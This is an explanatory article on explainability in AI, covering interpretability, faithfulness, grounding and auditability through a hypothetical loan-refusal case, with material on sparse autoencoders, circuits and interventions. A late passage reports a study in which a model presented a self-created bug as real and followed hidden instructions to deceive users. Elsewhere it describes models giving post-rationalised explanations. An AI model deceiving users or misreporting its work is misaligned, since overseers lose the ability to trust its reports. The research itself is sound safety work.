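# Interpretability, faithfulness, grounding and auditability as separate senses of explainability in AI

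## Why one word covers several questions

In artificial intelligence, "explainability" covers anything that lets people understand, check or contest what an AI system does. The research field is called explainable AI, or XAI. Someone who asks for an explainable system may want a model whose workings a person can follow, an explanation that helps its reader, a true account of why the model gave an output, a source that supports the output, or records that let outsiders check the system and the organisation that runs it. Each demand has its own research, definitions and tests, but the terms for them overlap in confusing ways.

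### A refused loan

A hypothetical bank uses a language-model assistant to assess loan applications. One applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,840 a month on existing debts, a debt ratio (payments divided by income) of 46%. The bank's lending policy caps this ratio at 43%. The assistant receives the application form, including the postcode, and passages that a search tool retrieves from the policy manual. It writes out some reasoning, recommends refusal and cites the paragraph that sets the cap. Software logs the case, and a loan officer reviews it. Five people then want to know why the assistant recommended refusal.

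The engineer who maintains the assistant wants to know where in its computation the model combines the income and the debt payments, whether any step amounts to comparing 46 with 43, and what would change if the bank redesigned the form. These questions concern interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself turns inputs into outputs. Interpretability is a relation between a person and a model. The model is not interpretable to the engineer if the engineer can print out every number in it but still cannot trace the refusal through them.

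None of that helps the applicant. As Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a refused borrower may want an explanation in order to strengthen the next application or to contest a flawed premise. Here, the applicant could strengthen the application by cutting monthly debt payments by $120, from $1,840 to $1,720, which would bring the debt-to-income ratio down to the ceiling. A flawed premise might be a car loan that the applicant has already paid off but that is still counted in the $1,840. Intelligibility is the degree to which an explanation helps a particular reader understand or decide better. The notice "debt-to-income threshold exceeded" fails by this standard if the applicant still doesn't know what to change or dispute after reading it.

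The bank also employs a validator, who tests models independently of the people who build them and suspects that the postcode affected the refusal. If the assistant recommends approval when only the postcode on the form is changed, then the ratio alone did not produce the refusal, whatever reasoning the assistant gives about ceilings. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately represents the computation that produced the model's output. The assistant's explanation is unfaithful if it gives the ratio as the reason when the postcode changed the result.

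Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and an unfaithful explanation can be very plausible. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people will accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation. A faithful explanation also doesn't show that the model is sound. The same paper describes a cancer classifier whose heat map may highlight the hospital's name on the scan. In that case, the map correctly shows what the model relies on, but the model is faulty.

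The loan officer checks whether the cited paragraph of the policy manual sets a ceiling of 43% for this kind of loan in the current edition. This is a test of grounding, which means that an identified source supports the claim. Grounding fails if the paragraph concerns mortgages or does not exist. Citation faithfulness is a stricter test, which requires that the cited passage both support the claim and have influenced the model to make it. If the model refused the loan because of the postcode and then cited a valid paragraph about debt ratios, the officer will still find that the paragraph supports the claim. Attaching a supporting citation or reason to an answer that was reached in another way is called post-rationalisation.

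Months later, a regulator with no particular interest in this applicant asks which version of the model was running, who approved it, how often officers overruled it, and what the bank did about the validator's suspicion. These questions concern auditability, the degree to which outsiders can check a system and its operator's conduct from records, documents and access. A log that holds only final recommendations is not enough, and neither is a thorough log that nobody outside the bank may read. A system can be auditable even when its records show that the bank behaved badly.

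### How the assistant produces an answer

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on supervised learning, in which an algorithm fits a model to many examples, each pairing an input with its correct output. The model is a calculation, and fitting it means adjusting the numbers in it, called parameters, to bring its outputs close to the correct ones. The separate items of input are called features. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models by logistic regression, which multiplies features such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments by weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. According to Lipton, FICO cites interpretability as one reason for using this method.

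A model fitted to examples learns whatever correlates with the output. In Lipton's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of training pictures. A classifier trained on them may label every orange object a basketball and still score well on similar test pictures. Similarly, a model trained on a bank's old files could learn to use postcodes if past refusals cluster in certain districts.

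A model's output is also separate from any decision that follows it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) describes a prediction as an AI system's primary output, that may be followed by recommendations, decisions and actions. A full account of the assistant's recommendation would therefore explain only part of the bank's refusal, because it would leave out what the loan officer did with the recommendation.

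A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the calculation again. In each run, many layers transform long lists of numbers, using billions of parameters in a large model. Developers set those parameters by training the model on very large amounts of text, and then usually on examples and ratings of good answers. They do not give any single parameter a meaning, whereas FICO's modellers do when they put a weight on late payments.

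Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so a written line such as "1,840 divided by 4,000 is 46%" can influence the refusal a few lines later. But most of the calculation behind each token never appears as text. The form also stays in the input, so the postcode on it can affect the recommendation directly, even if no written line mentions it. Reading the chain of thought therefore doesn't show which of its lines the answer depended on, or what else the answer depended on.

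The assistant uses the policy manual through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages from a document collection and adds them to the model's input. In a common design, engineers cut the manual into passages and use a second model to turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages on similar subjects lie close together. The system also makes a vector from the loan case, finds the nearest passages and gives their text to the language model along with the form. In some systems the model writes its citations one token at a time, like the rest of its answer, while others match finished sentences to passages afterwards. In either design, the model receives a passage, but the passage may have no effect on the answer. For example, the assistant might arrive at a 43% ceiling from lending rules in its training data and then cite the manual.

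### How the vocabulary became tangled

Lipton's essay first circulated in 2016, when many researchers were already calling their models interpretable. He argued that the task was underspecified, since few of them defined the term or justified the claim. His reading of the literature suggested that they shared no definition, which gave claims about interpretability what he called a "quasi-scientific character". Researchers wanted interpretability for several reasons, including trust, causal discovery and fairness, and pursued it in two ways. Some built models with a transparent mechanism, a property he subdivides further, and others explained a model's decisions after the fact. People can offer only the second kind of explanation. They give reasons for their decisions although nobody can inspect the brain that made them, and they may decide by one process and explain by another.

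He also argued that because an accuracy score needs only predictions and correct answers, anyone who asks for more must have an objective that the score leaves out. At the bank, for example, the five people would still have no answers to their questions even if the assistant had agreed with the best underwriters on every past application.

Gilpin and colleagues similarly complained in 2022 that "explanation" is a suitcase word, a term from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for words into which different people pack different meanings. Their example is a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs, the passenger needs to hear that the manoeuvre was meant to save a life, and a court wants the rules behind it so that it can assign responsibility for the damage. The paper calls an explanation made for one of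 these purposes useless for the others. That seems too strong, because if the bank's validator shows that the postcode changed the result, the applicant and the regulator will both want to know.

Writers who point out this confusion can still fall into it. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, warn that people use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, but they mix up the terms twice themselves. They credit the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim with a definition of explainability, and Lipton with a scheme that places interpretability under explainability. In two footnotes added after publication, they acknowledge that Doshi-Velez and Kim were defining interpretability and that Lipton's overarching term is also interpretability. The mistake is easy to make because Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, roughly the ability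 to present a system's behaviour in a way that humans can understand, fits both terms equally well.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, divides the literature into three views of how interpretability relates to explainability. The first holds that a model with a transparent mechanism explains its outputs by default, which makes interpretability the precondition of explainability. The second holds the reverse, that explainable models are interpretable by default, while some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. The third treats the two terms as synonyms. Zhong himself defines interpreting as making sense of something and explaining as conveying that sense to somebody else. He notes that these are working definitions relative to an observer, not measurement scales, and that describing an explanation method in these terms does not establish that its explanations are faithful or that anyone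 understands them.

### What the standards bodies define

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) argued that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST wrote that transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability can answer "how" it made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made that decision and what the output means to the user. NIST's "explainability" is thus close to what an engineer would call interpretability, and its "interpretability" is close to intelligibility. An engineer and a compliance officer who have each read their own field's literature could use the two words in swapped senses without noticing. None of the three questions separates a true answer to "why" from a merely convincing one, so NIST's scheme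 has no term for the validator's concern. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as the umbrella term, defined as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". ITI (2022), a technology industry association, had repeated an earlier definition from what it called the applicable ISO standard. That definition required only that the system express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. Under the 2025 definition, a particular audience must comprehend the reasons, so a bank would have to test its notices on applicants to establish that they do.

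The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC document allows two kinds of reason. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information sufficient for choosing the decision, with no assumption about what affected the process. The draft defines an explanation as an expression of either one in a way that humans can understand. So the sentence "the debt ratio is 46% and the ceiling is 43%" would qualify as an explanation of the refusal even if the postcode had caused the refusal, since the ratio is sufficient to refuse. The validator can still use the draft's terms to insist on a rationale.

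The word "interpretability" alone has at least six meanings across these works.

| Source | What "interpretability" means there | Nearest of the five senses |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | An overarching term for transparent mechanisms and after-the-fact explanations | Several at once |
| Gilpin and colleagues | How understandable the form of an explanation is to its audience | Intelligibility |
| Kieser and colleagues | Chiefly, after-the-fact explanation of outputs | Intelligibility, with faithfulness left open |
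| Zhong | How far an observer can derive meaningful understanding from an event, representation, model or account | Interpretability and intelligibility together |
| NIST | The meaning of an output in the light of the system's purpose | Intelligibility |
| ISO/IEC, draft, "intrinsic interpretability" | The model holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form | Interpretability |

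The loan officer's question falls outside both standards bodies' definitions. It asks whether a paragraph in the manual sets a 43% ceiling, and the answer reveals nothing about how the assistant works or what caused its behaviour. The two bodies treat the regulator's question differently. NIST lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system, and notes only that explainable systems can be documented and audited more thoroughly. ISO/IEC includes auditors and regulators among the audiences whose objectives explainability should serve.

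## Interpretability of the model itself

Suppose the bank replaced its assistant with a short scorecard. The card gives 30 points for a debt ratio above 43%, 25 for a missed payment and 15 for less than two years in the current job, and the bank refuses anyone who reaches 50. An applicant with a high ratio and a missed payment scores 55, so the bank refuses the loan. If the ratio were 43% or lower, the same applicant would score 25 and the bank would lend. The card is the whole model, so anyone who can add can follow how it turns an application into a recommendation.

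Most people would call this card transparent. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* divides transparency into three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

### Three kinds of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can consider all of it at once, or can at least work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. The card has three yes-or-no questions, so there are only eight possible sets of answers, and a loan officer can score all eight in a minute. The officer would then notice that the bank refuses only people who have both a high ratio and a missed payment. A short time in the job adds 15 points, but these never change a decision, because they bring the total to only 45 with a high ratio alone and 40 with a missed payment alone.

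Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Every line of the card meets this condition, although a line such as "25 points for segment 7B" would fail it despite using the same arithmetic, because "segment 7B" has no intuitive meaning. A reader can understand every line and still misunderstand which inputs affect the outcome. Someone who read only the weights would think that time in the job counts half as much as the debt ratio, but it has no effect on who gets a loan.

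Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that produced the model. Lipton notes that for linear models, researchers can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data they have not yet seen. They have no such proof for deep neural networks, whose training methods work well in practice for reasons nobody fully understands. The card alone doesn't show whether the procedure behind it was transparent in this sense. If a credit committee chose the points by hand, there is no learning algorithm to understand. If an analyst fitted a logistic regression and rounded the weights, the proof covers the regression but not the rounding.

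Simulatability may need to be divided into two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction, because the two can differ enormously. An officer can follow one applicant through a decision tree by answering twenty yes-or-no questions, even though the full tree may have more than a million endpoints.

If the scorecard grew to 500 features, many of them correlated, an officer taking five seconds a line could still compute one applicant's score in about 42 minutes, but could no longer survey the possible applicants or spot a line that never matters. The individual weights would also become unreliable. Suppose one line scores whether the debt ratio on the application form exceeds 43%, another scores the same for the ratio in the credit file, and nearly every applicant has the same answer to both. Points of 30 and 0, 15 and 15, or 50 and −20 all add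 up to 30 for an applicant with two high ratios. The three scorecards treat almost everybody alike, but a reader of the last one would conclude that a high ratio in the credit file counts in the applicant's favour. In Lipton's medical example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

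Correlated inputs can undermine the proof that training a linear model converges to a unique solution. If two inputs always have the same value, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the data equally well, and the analyst has to add a penalty on large weights to single out one pair. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

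The bank's assistant is not compact. Even a language model with one billion parameters, small by current standards, performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 32 years to reproduce a single token.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that institutions should avoid black box models when a decision can do someone serious harm (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, 2019). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any person to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

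Her first premise concerns the usual remedy of keeping the complicated model and explaining it with a simpler one fitted afterwards. If the simple model matched the original in every case, the institution could discard the original. Otherwise, some of its explanations are wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and the people affected can't tell which group they are in.

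The second premise is that people must be able to catch mistakes in individual cases. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. It can use more than a hundred items of information, and an unnoticed typing error in one may affect a person's bail or parole. On the short scorecard, an applicant who had never missed a payment would see the mistaken 25 points immediately.

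The third and most disputed premise is that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Rudin limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as the columns of a credit file. She cites a rule list using only age, sex and number of prior offences that predicted rearrest in Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS. She also argues that many different models usually fit a finite set of data almost equally well, and that if this set of models is large, it probably includes a simple one. She concludes that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

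Put that way, the conclusion is hard to reject, but the argument depends on how often a good interpretable model exists. Rudin's general reason makes one likely in some settings but can't establish that a particular dataset has one, or that an analyst will find it. Small losses of accuracy also matter at scale. For a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year, losing half a percentage point means 500 more wrong decisions.

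Lipton argues that a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match a neural network that works on nearly raw data, and that those features may mean little to a reader. He cites a comparison on clinical records in which linear models approached the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only by giving up decomposability. Such a model keeps its accuracy and is still regarded as interpretable, but it has lost much of what made it so. He also warns that preferring transparent models may win doctors' trust in the short term while holding back improvements in health care.

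Recent evidence favours Rudin on the kind of data she had in mind. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven generalised additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets, in 68,500 training runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A generalised additive model fits a separate curve to each feature and adds up the results, so a reader can look at the curve for the debt ratio and see how the prediction changes as the ratio rises. Their finding doesn't extend to free text or images, and a model with hundreds of curves would have the same problem as the card with 500 lines.

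A readable model can be more valuable than its accuracy on test data suggests. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have endangered them. A doctor who could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk could correct the model before anyone used it.

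The bank could partly follow Rudin by using the language model only to read documents and fill in the three answers on the scorecard. The officer could then trace any refusal to the points. But if the language model counted a car loan that the applicant had already paid off, the error would come from its reading of the documents, which nobody can trace in the same way.

### Features as directions

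When people cannot simplify or replace a model, researchers have tried to recover an understandable account of its computation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker et al., 2025) distinguishes this work, mechanistic interpretability, from local explanation, which concerns why a model gave a particular output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) describes a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm simpler than the network, together with a mapping that locates the algorithm's steps in the network.

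Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers that a network computes for a particular input. (Parameters stay the same from one input to the next.) A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a long list of these numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds to its values. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, since it may respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore look for features in directions, which are fixed combinations of the numbers.

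Suppose an activation is (5, 5), the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents "debt", and the direction (0.8, −0.6) represents "employment". Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives the strength of each feature, which is 3 + 4 = 7 for debt and 4 − 3 = 1 for employment. Neither strength can be read from a single entry of the activation. An engineer can remove debt by subtracting seven times its direction. This leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a debt strength of 0 and the same employment strength of 1.

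These two directions are perpendicular, so the engineer can change one feature without changing the other. A list of two numbers allows only two perpendicular directions. Language models appear to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in the list, which is possible because only a few concepts are active at a time. But the directions overlap, and nobody knows in advance what they are.

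A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network used to look for directions in a model's activations that represent concepts. It takes an activation *x* and computes a much longer list of feature strengths, *f* = ReLU(*Ax* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then approximately reconstructs the activation as *x̂* = *Df* + *c*. Training adjusts *A*, *b*, *D* and *c* to reduce the sum of the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* and a penalty on the total feature strength. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so each activation is described by a few features. Each column of *D* is a candidate direction for a concept. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and proposes a label, such as "overdue payments".

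A convincing label is weak evidence that a model has learned anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random parameters. Automated scores of how well labels fitted the features were similar for the random and trained networks. One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input, so a feature can respond reliably to a certain word even though the network was never trained. Features in trained models may still reflect something the model learned, but a label score can't show that the model uses them, so researchers need to show this separately.

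### Circuits and interventions

Features describe what an activation contains at one point, but not how the model gets from one feature to the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that researchers use circuits to represent how components interact across layers to produce a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's graph of units and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. In the bank's assistant, a circuit for the debt rule might include components that carry the income and payments forward, others that form something like a ratio, and others that respond when that ratio passes 43%.

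Researchers can search for a mechanistic explanation of a model's behaviour in two ways. They can first find a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, and then interpret it. They judge this part by its circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full model's. A part that matched the full model's recommendation on 96 of 100 files would have an error of 4%. Alternatively, they can first write down an algorithm, such as "divide, then compare", and then look for places in the network that behave like its intermediate steps. They test the match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether both give the same new output.

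Both approaches depend on interventions. A feature for the postcode may be strong whenever the assistant recommends refusal without causing that recommendation. To test whether it does, the engineer changes the feature, keeps the application the same, and sees whether the recommendation changes. The engineer can set a component's activation to zero (zero ablation), to an average (mean ablation), to its value on some other input (resampling), or to its value on an input chosen for the purpose (patching).

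The choice of replacement value for a neuron can reverse the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons, which are single units in the network. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin in favour of the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions hardly changed the margin, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The answer therefore depended on the neurons having their usual values. Yavuz found no evidence that those values carried information about a particular city, although the zeroing result alone would suggest that they did.

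### Changing an unspoken step

In a stronger test, researchers replace one specific idea with another and predict the new answer in advance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Anthropic, mainly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete this correctly, the model must somehow get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

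To find a direction for "spider", the researchers developed a method called the Jacobian lens. A small change to the residual stream at a middle layer passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how each small change in the one produces a change in the other. Because the Jacobian for a single prompt reflects the peculiarities of that prompt, they averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

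*J*(layer) = average of ∂*h*(final layer, token *t′*) / ∂*h*(layer, token *t*), for all *t′* at or after *t*

Here *h* is the residual stream. Multiplying this matrix by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to write "spider" now or later. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method needs no training and its directions are already labeled, but it can name only concepts that have a single token.

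The researchers then measured the activation along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two values, leaving everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps made the predicted new answer the model's top answer in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

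Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network, at the median, than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the "ant" direction simply contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps should work at the same depth.

To test whether other directions might have worked just as well, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different words. They split this representation into a part made of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10 to 15% of the variance, but on 90 prompts, swapping it alone produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's lens values at their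 original levels, the success rate fell to 6%.

The causal evidence for these prompts is therefore strong, but it comes from a company studying its own models. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and their replies appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers repeated several experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and considered the core claims replicated. Their results for unspoken factual steps were less clear, because swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda attributed this to an easy set of questions with closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed to replicate,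 perhaps because the researchers made mistakes or because the model was weaker.

Gurnee and colleagues also interpret their directions as a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness in which many processes in the brain share a small store of information. The swaps don't depend on that interpretation. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, take no position on it, but show mathematically that the lens favours coherent features, roughly those along which small disturbances grow most and consistently as they spread through the model. The lens could therefore miss a feature that influences the output but lacks this property.

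### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the field's own criteria justify saying that a successful intervention has identified *the* mechanism. They trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could enumerate the possible explanations. One function was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is true but not both. It could also check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accept either case. The two procedures always give the same output but go through different intermediate steps.

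In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, each in several places. They also worked in the other direction, first finding circuits and then interpreting them. Many circuits computed XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations. The explanations conflicted with one another even though they all fully met the standard.

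The problem seems to persist in networks larger than toy ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of it in Pythia, a family of research language models, at sizes of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz studied the question using a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. Yavuz asked whether all the neurons in a group like this are necessary.

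He wrote 20 questions with an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and kept those that each of three small models answered correctly. For each question he chose twelve neurons and copied in the values they had when the model answered only the first step ("France"). He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. He counted an answer as flipped when the model scored the intermediate step above the correct answer.

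| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Generated answer began with the intermediate step | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answer flipped by all twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Of those, questions where two non-overlapping subsets each flipped it | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Fewest neurons that flipped the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer, so the selected neurons mattered. But the full group was rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 flipped cases, non-overlapping subsets of it could each flip the answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model had been less confident of its answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data. He also identified these subsets from the models' scores, without checking the text the models would generate. Copying in values from an unrelated question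 also weakened the correct answer, so part of the effect was disruption that had nothing to do with the intermediate step.

How well a circuit explains a model also depends on its level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components with circuits made of single neurons. The circuits of large components were consistent across examples of a task, but they overlapped heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. The neuron circuits were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. A circuit for assessing loans might therefore be too general to explain how the model assesses loans in particular, or too specific to one applicant to explain how it assesses the next.

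Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. One pragmatic answer they discuss is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or manipulate the model. That standard would suit an engineer who wants to correct a fault and can test the result, but it suits the bank's validator less well. If the postcode can affect the recommendation by two routes, a faultless account of one is incomplete, and disabling that route may leave the other in place.

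### What partial knowledge of a model allows

Someone who knows the short scorecard can predict every decision before the bank makes it. Someone who knows a language model's internals can make narrower predictions, which then have to be tested. After finding "spider" at a middle layer, a researcher can predict the effect of replacing it with "ant" and will be right more often than not. The same method did worse when Gurnee and colleagues used one fixed swap, such as China for France, across prompts that asked for different facts about the same thing. The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present.

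An edit may also change one behaviour without changing a related one. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So the bank's engineer could not assume that an edit that changes the assistant's statements about an application also changes how it assesses that application.

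Finding nothing is even harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters it has written, yet the lens found no numbers while it did so. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked for the count or for something that depended on it. The assistant might likewise have a habitual association between a district and refusal that the lens never shows as a named concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring with the lens is enough to detect dangerous behaviour. Nanda, in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, expects the tool to be a source of hypotheses for investigators and to produce many false positives. If the engineer did find a postcode feature, the next step would be to remove it and rerun the application.

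Partial knowledge can also guide training. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, then tested it without interruptions. In 27 test cases, a software agent had failed to find a bug, had created one itself, and had to report its progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Training had strengthened directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", and when the researchers removed 176 of these, the score rose to 0.22. In a second set of tests, the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive users. Training cut the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the corresponding directions raised it only to 0.23, so part of the improvement came from changes the researchers had not located.

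## Explanations that help the people who read them

An engineer who found a postcode feature inside the bank's assistant would learn something about the model, but the applicant would still have only a notice that reads "debt-to-income threshold exceeded". A loan officer who knows the lending policy can use that notice at once, even if the applicant cannot. Whether an explanation is intelligible therefore depends on who reads it and what they want to know, so nobody can measure intelligibility by inspecting the explanation alone.

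### What people want when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller drew on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to describe how people explain things to one another. He thought AI researchers relied too heavily on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. In his account, everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

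A person who asks why something happened usually has an alternative in mind, which philosophers call the foil. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, so the answer only has to say that the ratio is 46% and the cap is 43%. It can leave out the applicant's steady job and complete paperwork, because they would be the same in an approval. A different foil needs a different answer. If the applicant asks why the bank didn't offer a smaller loan, the useful reply is that the cap applies to existing debts, so borrowing less would not help.

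People also leave out most of the causes that remain. The ratio might be too high because of a car loan, a pay cut last year and the bank's choice of 43% as the cap, and an explainer picks the one or two that seem unusual or that the listener could change. Miller adds that naming a cause generally works better than quoting a probability. An applicant can't act on the statement "Applicants like you default 12% of the time." But selecting causes can also introduce errors, since a notice that cites the ratio and omits the postcode might satisfy the applicant completely while misdescribing why the bank refused the loan.

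Explanation is social because the explainer tries to supply what the listener lacks, and the listener can reply. If the applicant says that the car loan ended in March, a good loan officer checks the file and revises the explanation. The applicant can't have this exchange with a printed notice. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 articles on user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that most explanations are still static, although more researchers are trying interactive ones.

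Miller's account describes how people explain things, but an explanation that fits it may still be false or insufficient. An applicant may need the full list of debts the bank counted to contest the refusal, even though nobody would recite that list in conversation.

### How researchers test whether an explanation helps

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). An application-grounded test uses the real users and the real task. The bank would give its loan officers explanations on actual files and count how many wrong recommendations they caught. A human-grounded test keeps the people but simplifies the task. Lay participants might read an explanation and then predict the model's output, or pick the better of two explanations. A functionally grounded test involves no people. A researcher computes a proxy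 for quality, such as the number of words in the notice. This takes little effort, but deleting a sentence would improve the word count even if the applicant needed that sentence. The bank therefore learns little from the proxy unless somebody has already shown that it tracks what readers understand.

Tests with people also measure different outcomes, and studies often merge them. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier schemes that list satisfaction, users' mental models, trust and task performance side by side. A questionnaire can show whether an applicant feels informed. A researcher could separately test whether the applicant can predict the model, by asking whether paying off the car loan would change the recommendation. For a loan officer, the explanation might lead to appropriate reliance, which means accepting the assistant's recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when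 they are wrong. (Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance.) The officer might also make more accurate decisions than without the explanation.

Improving one of these outcomes does not necessarily improve another. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to turn numerical explanations of a model into short stories. People who read the stories understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw numbers, but they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions.

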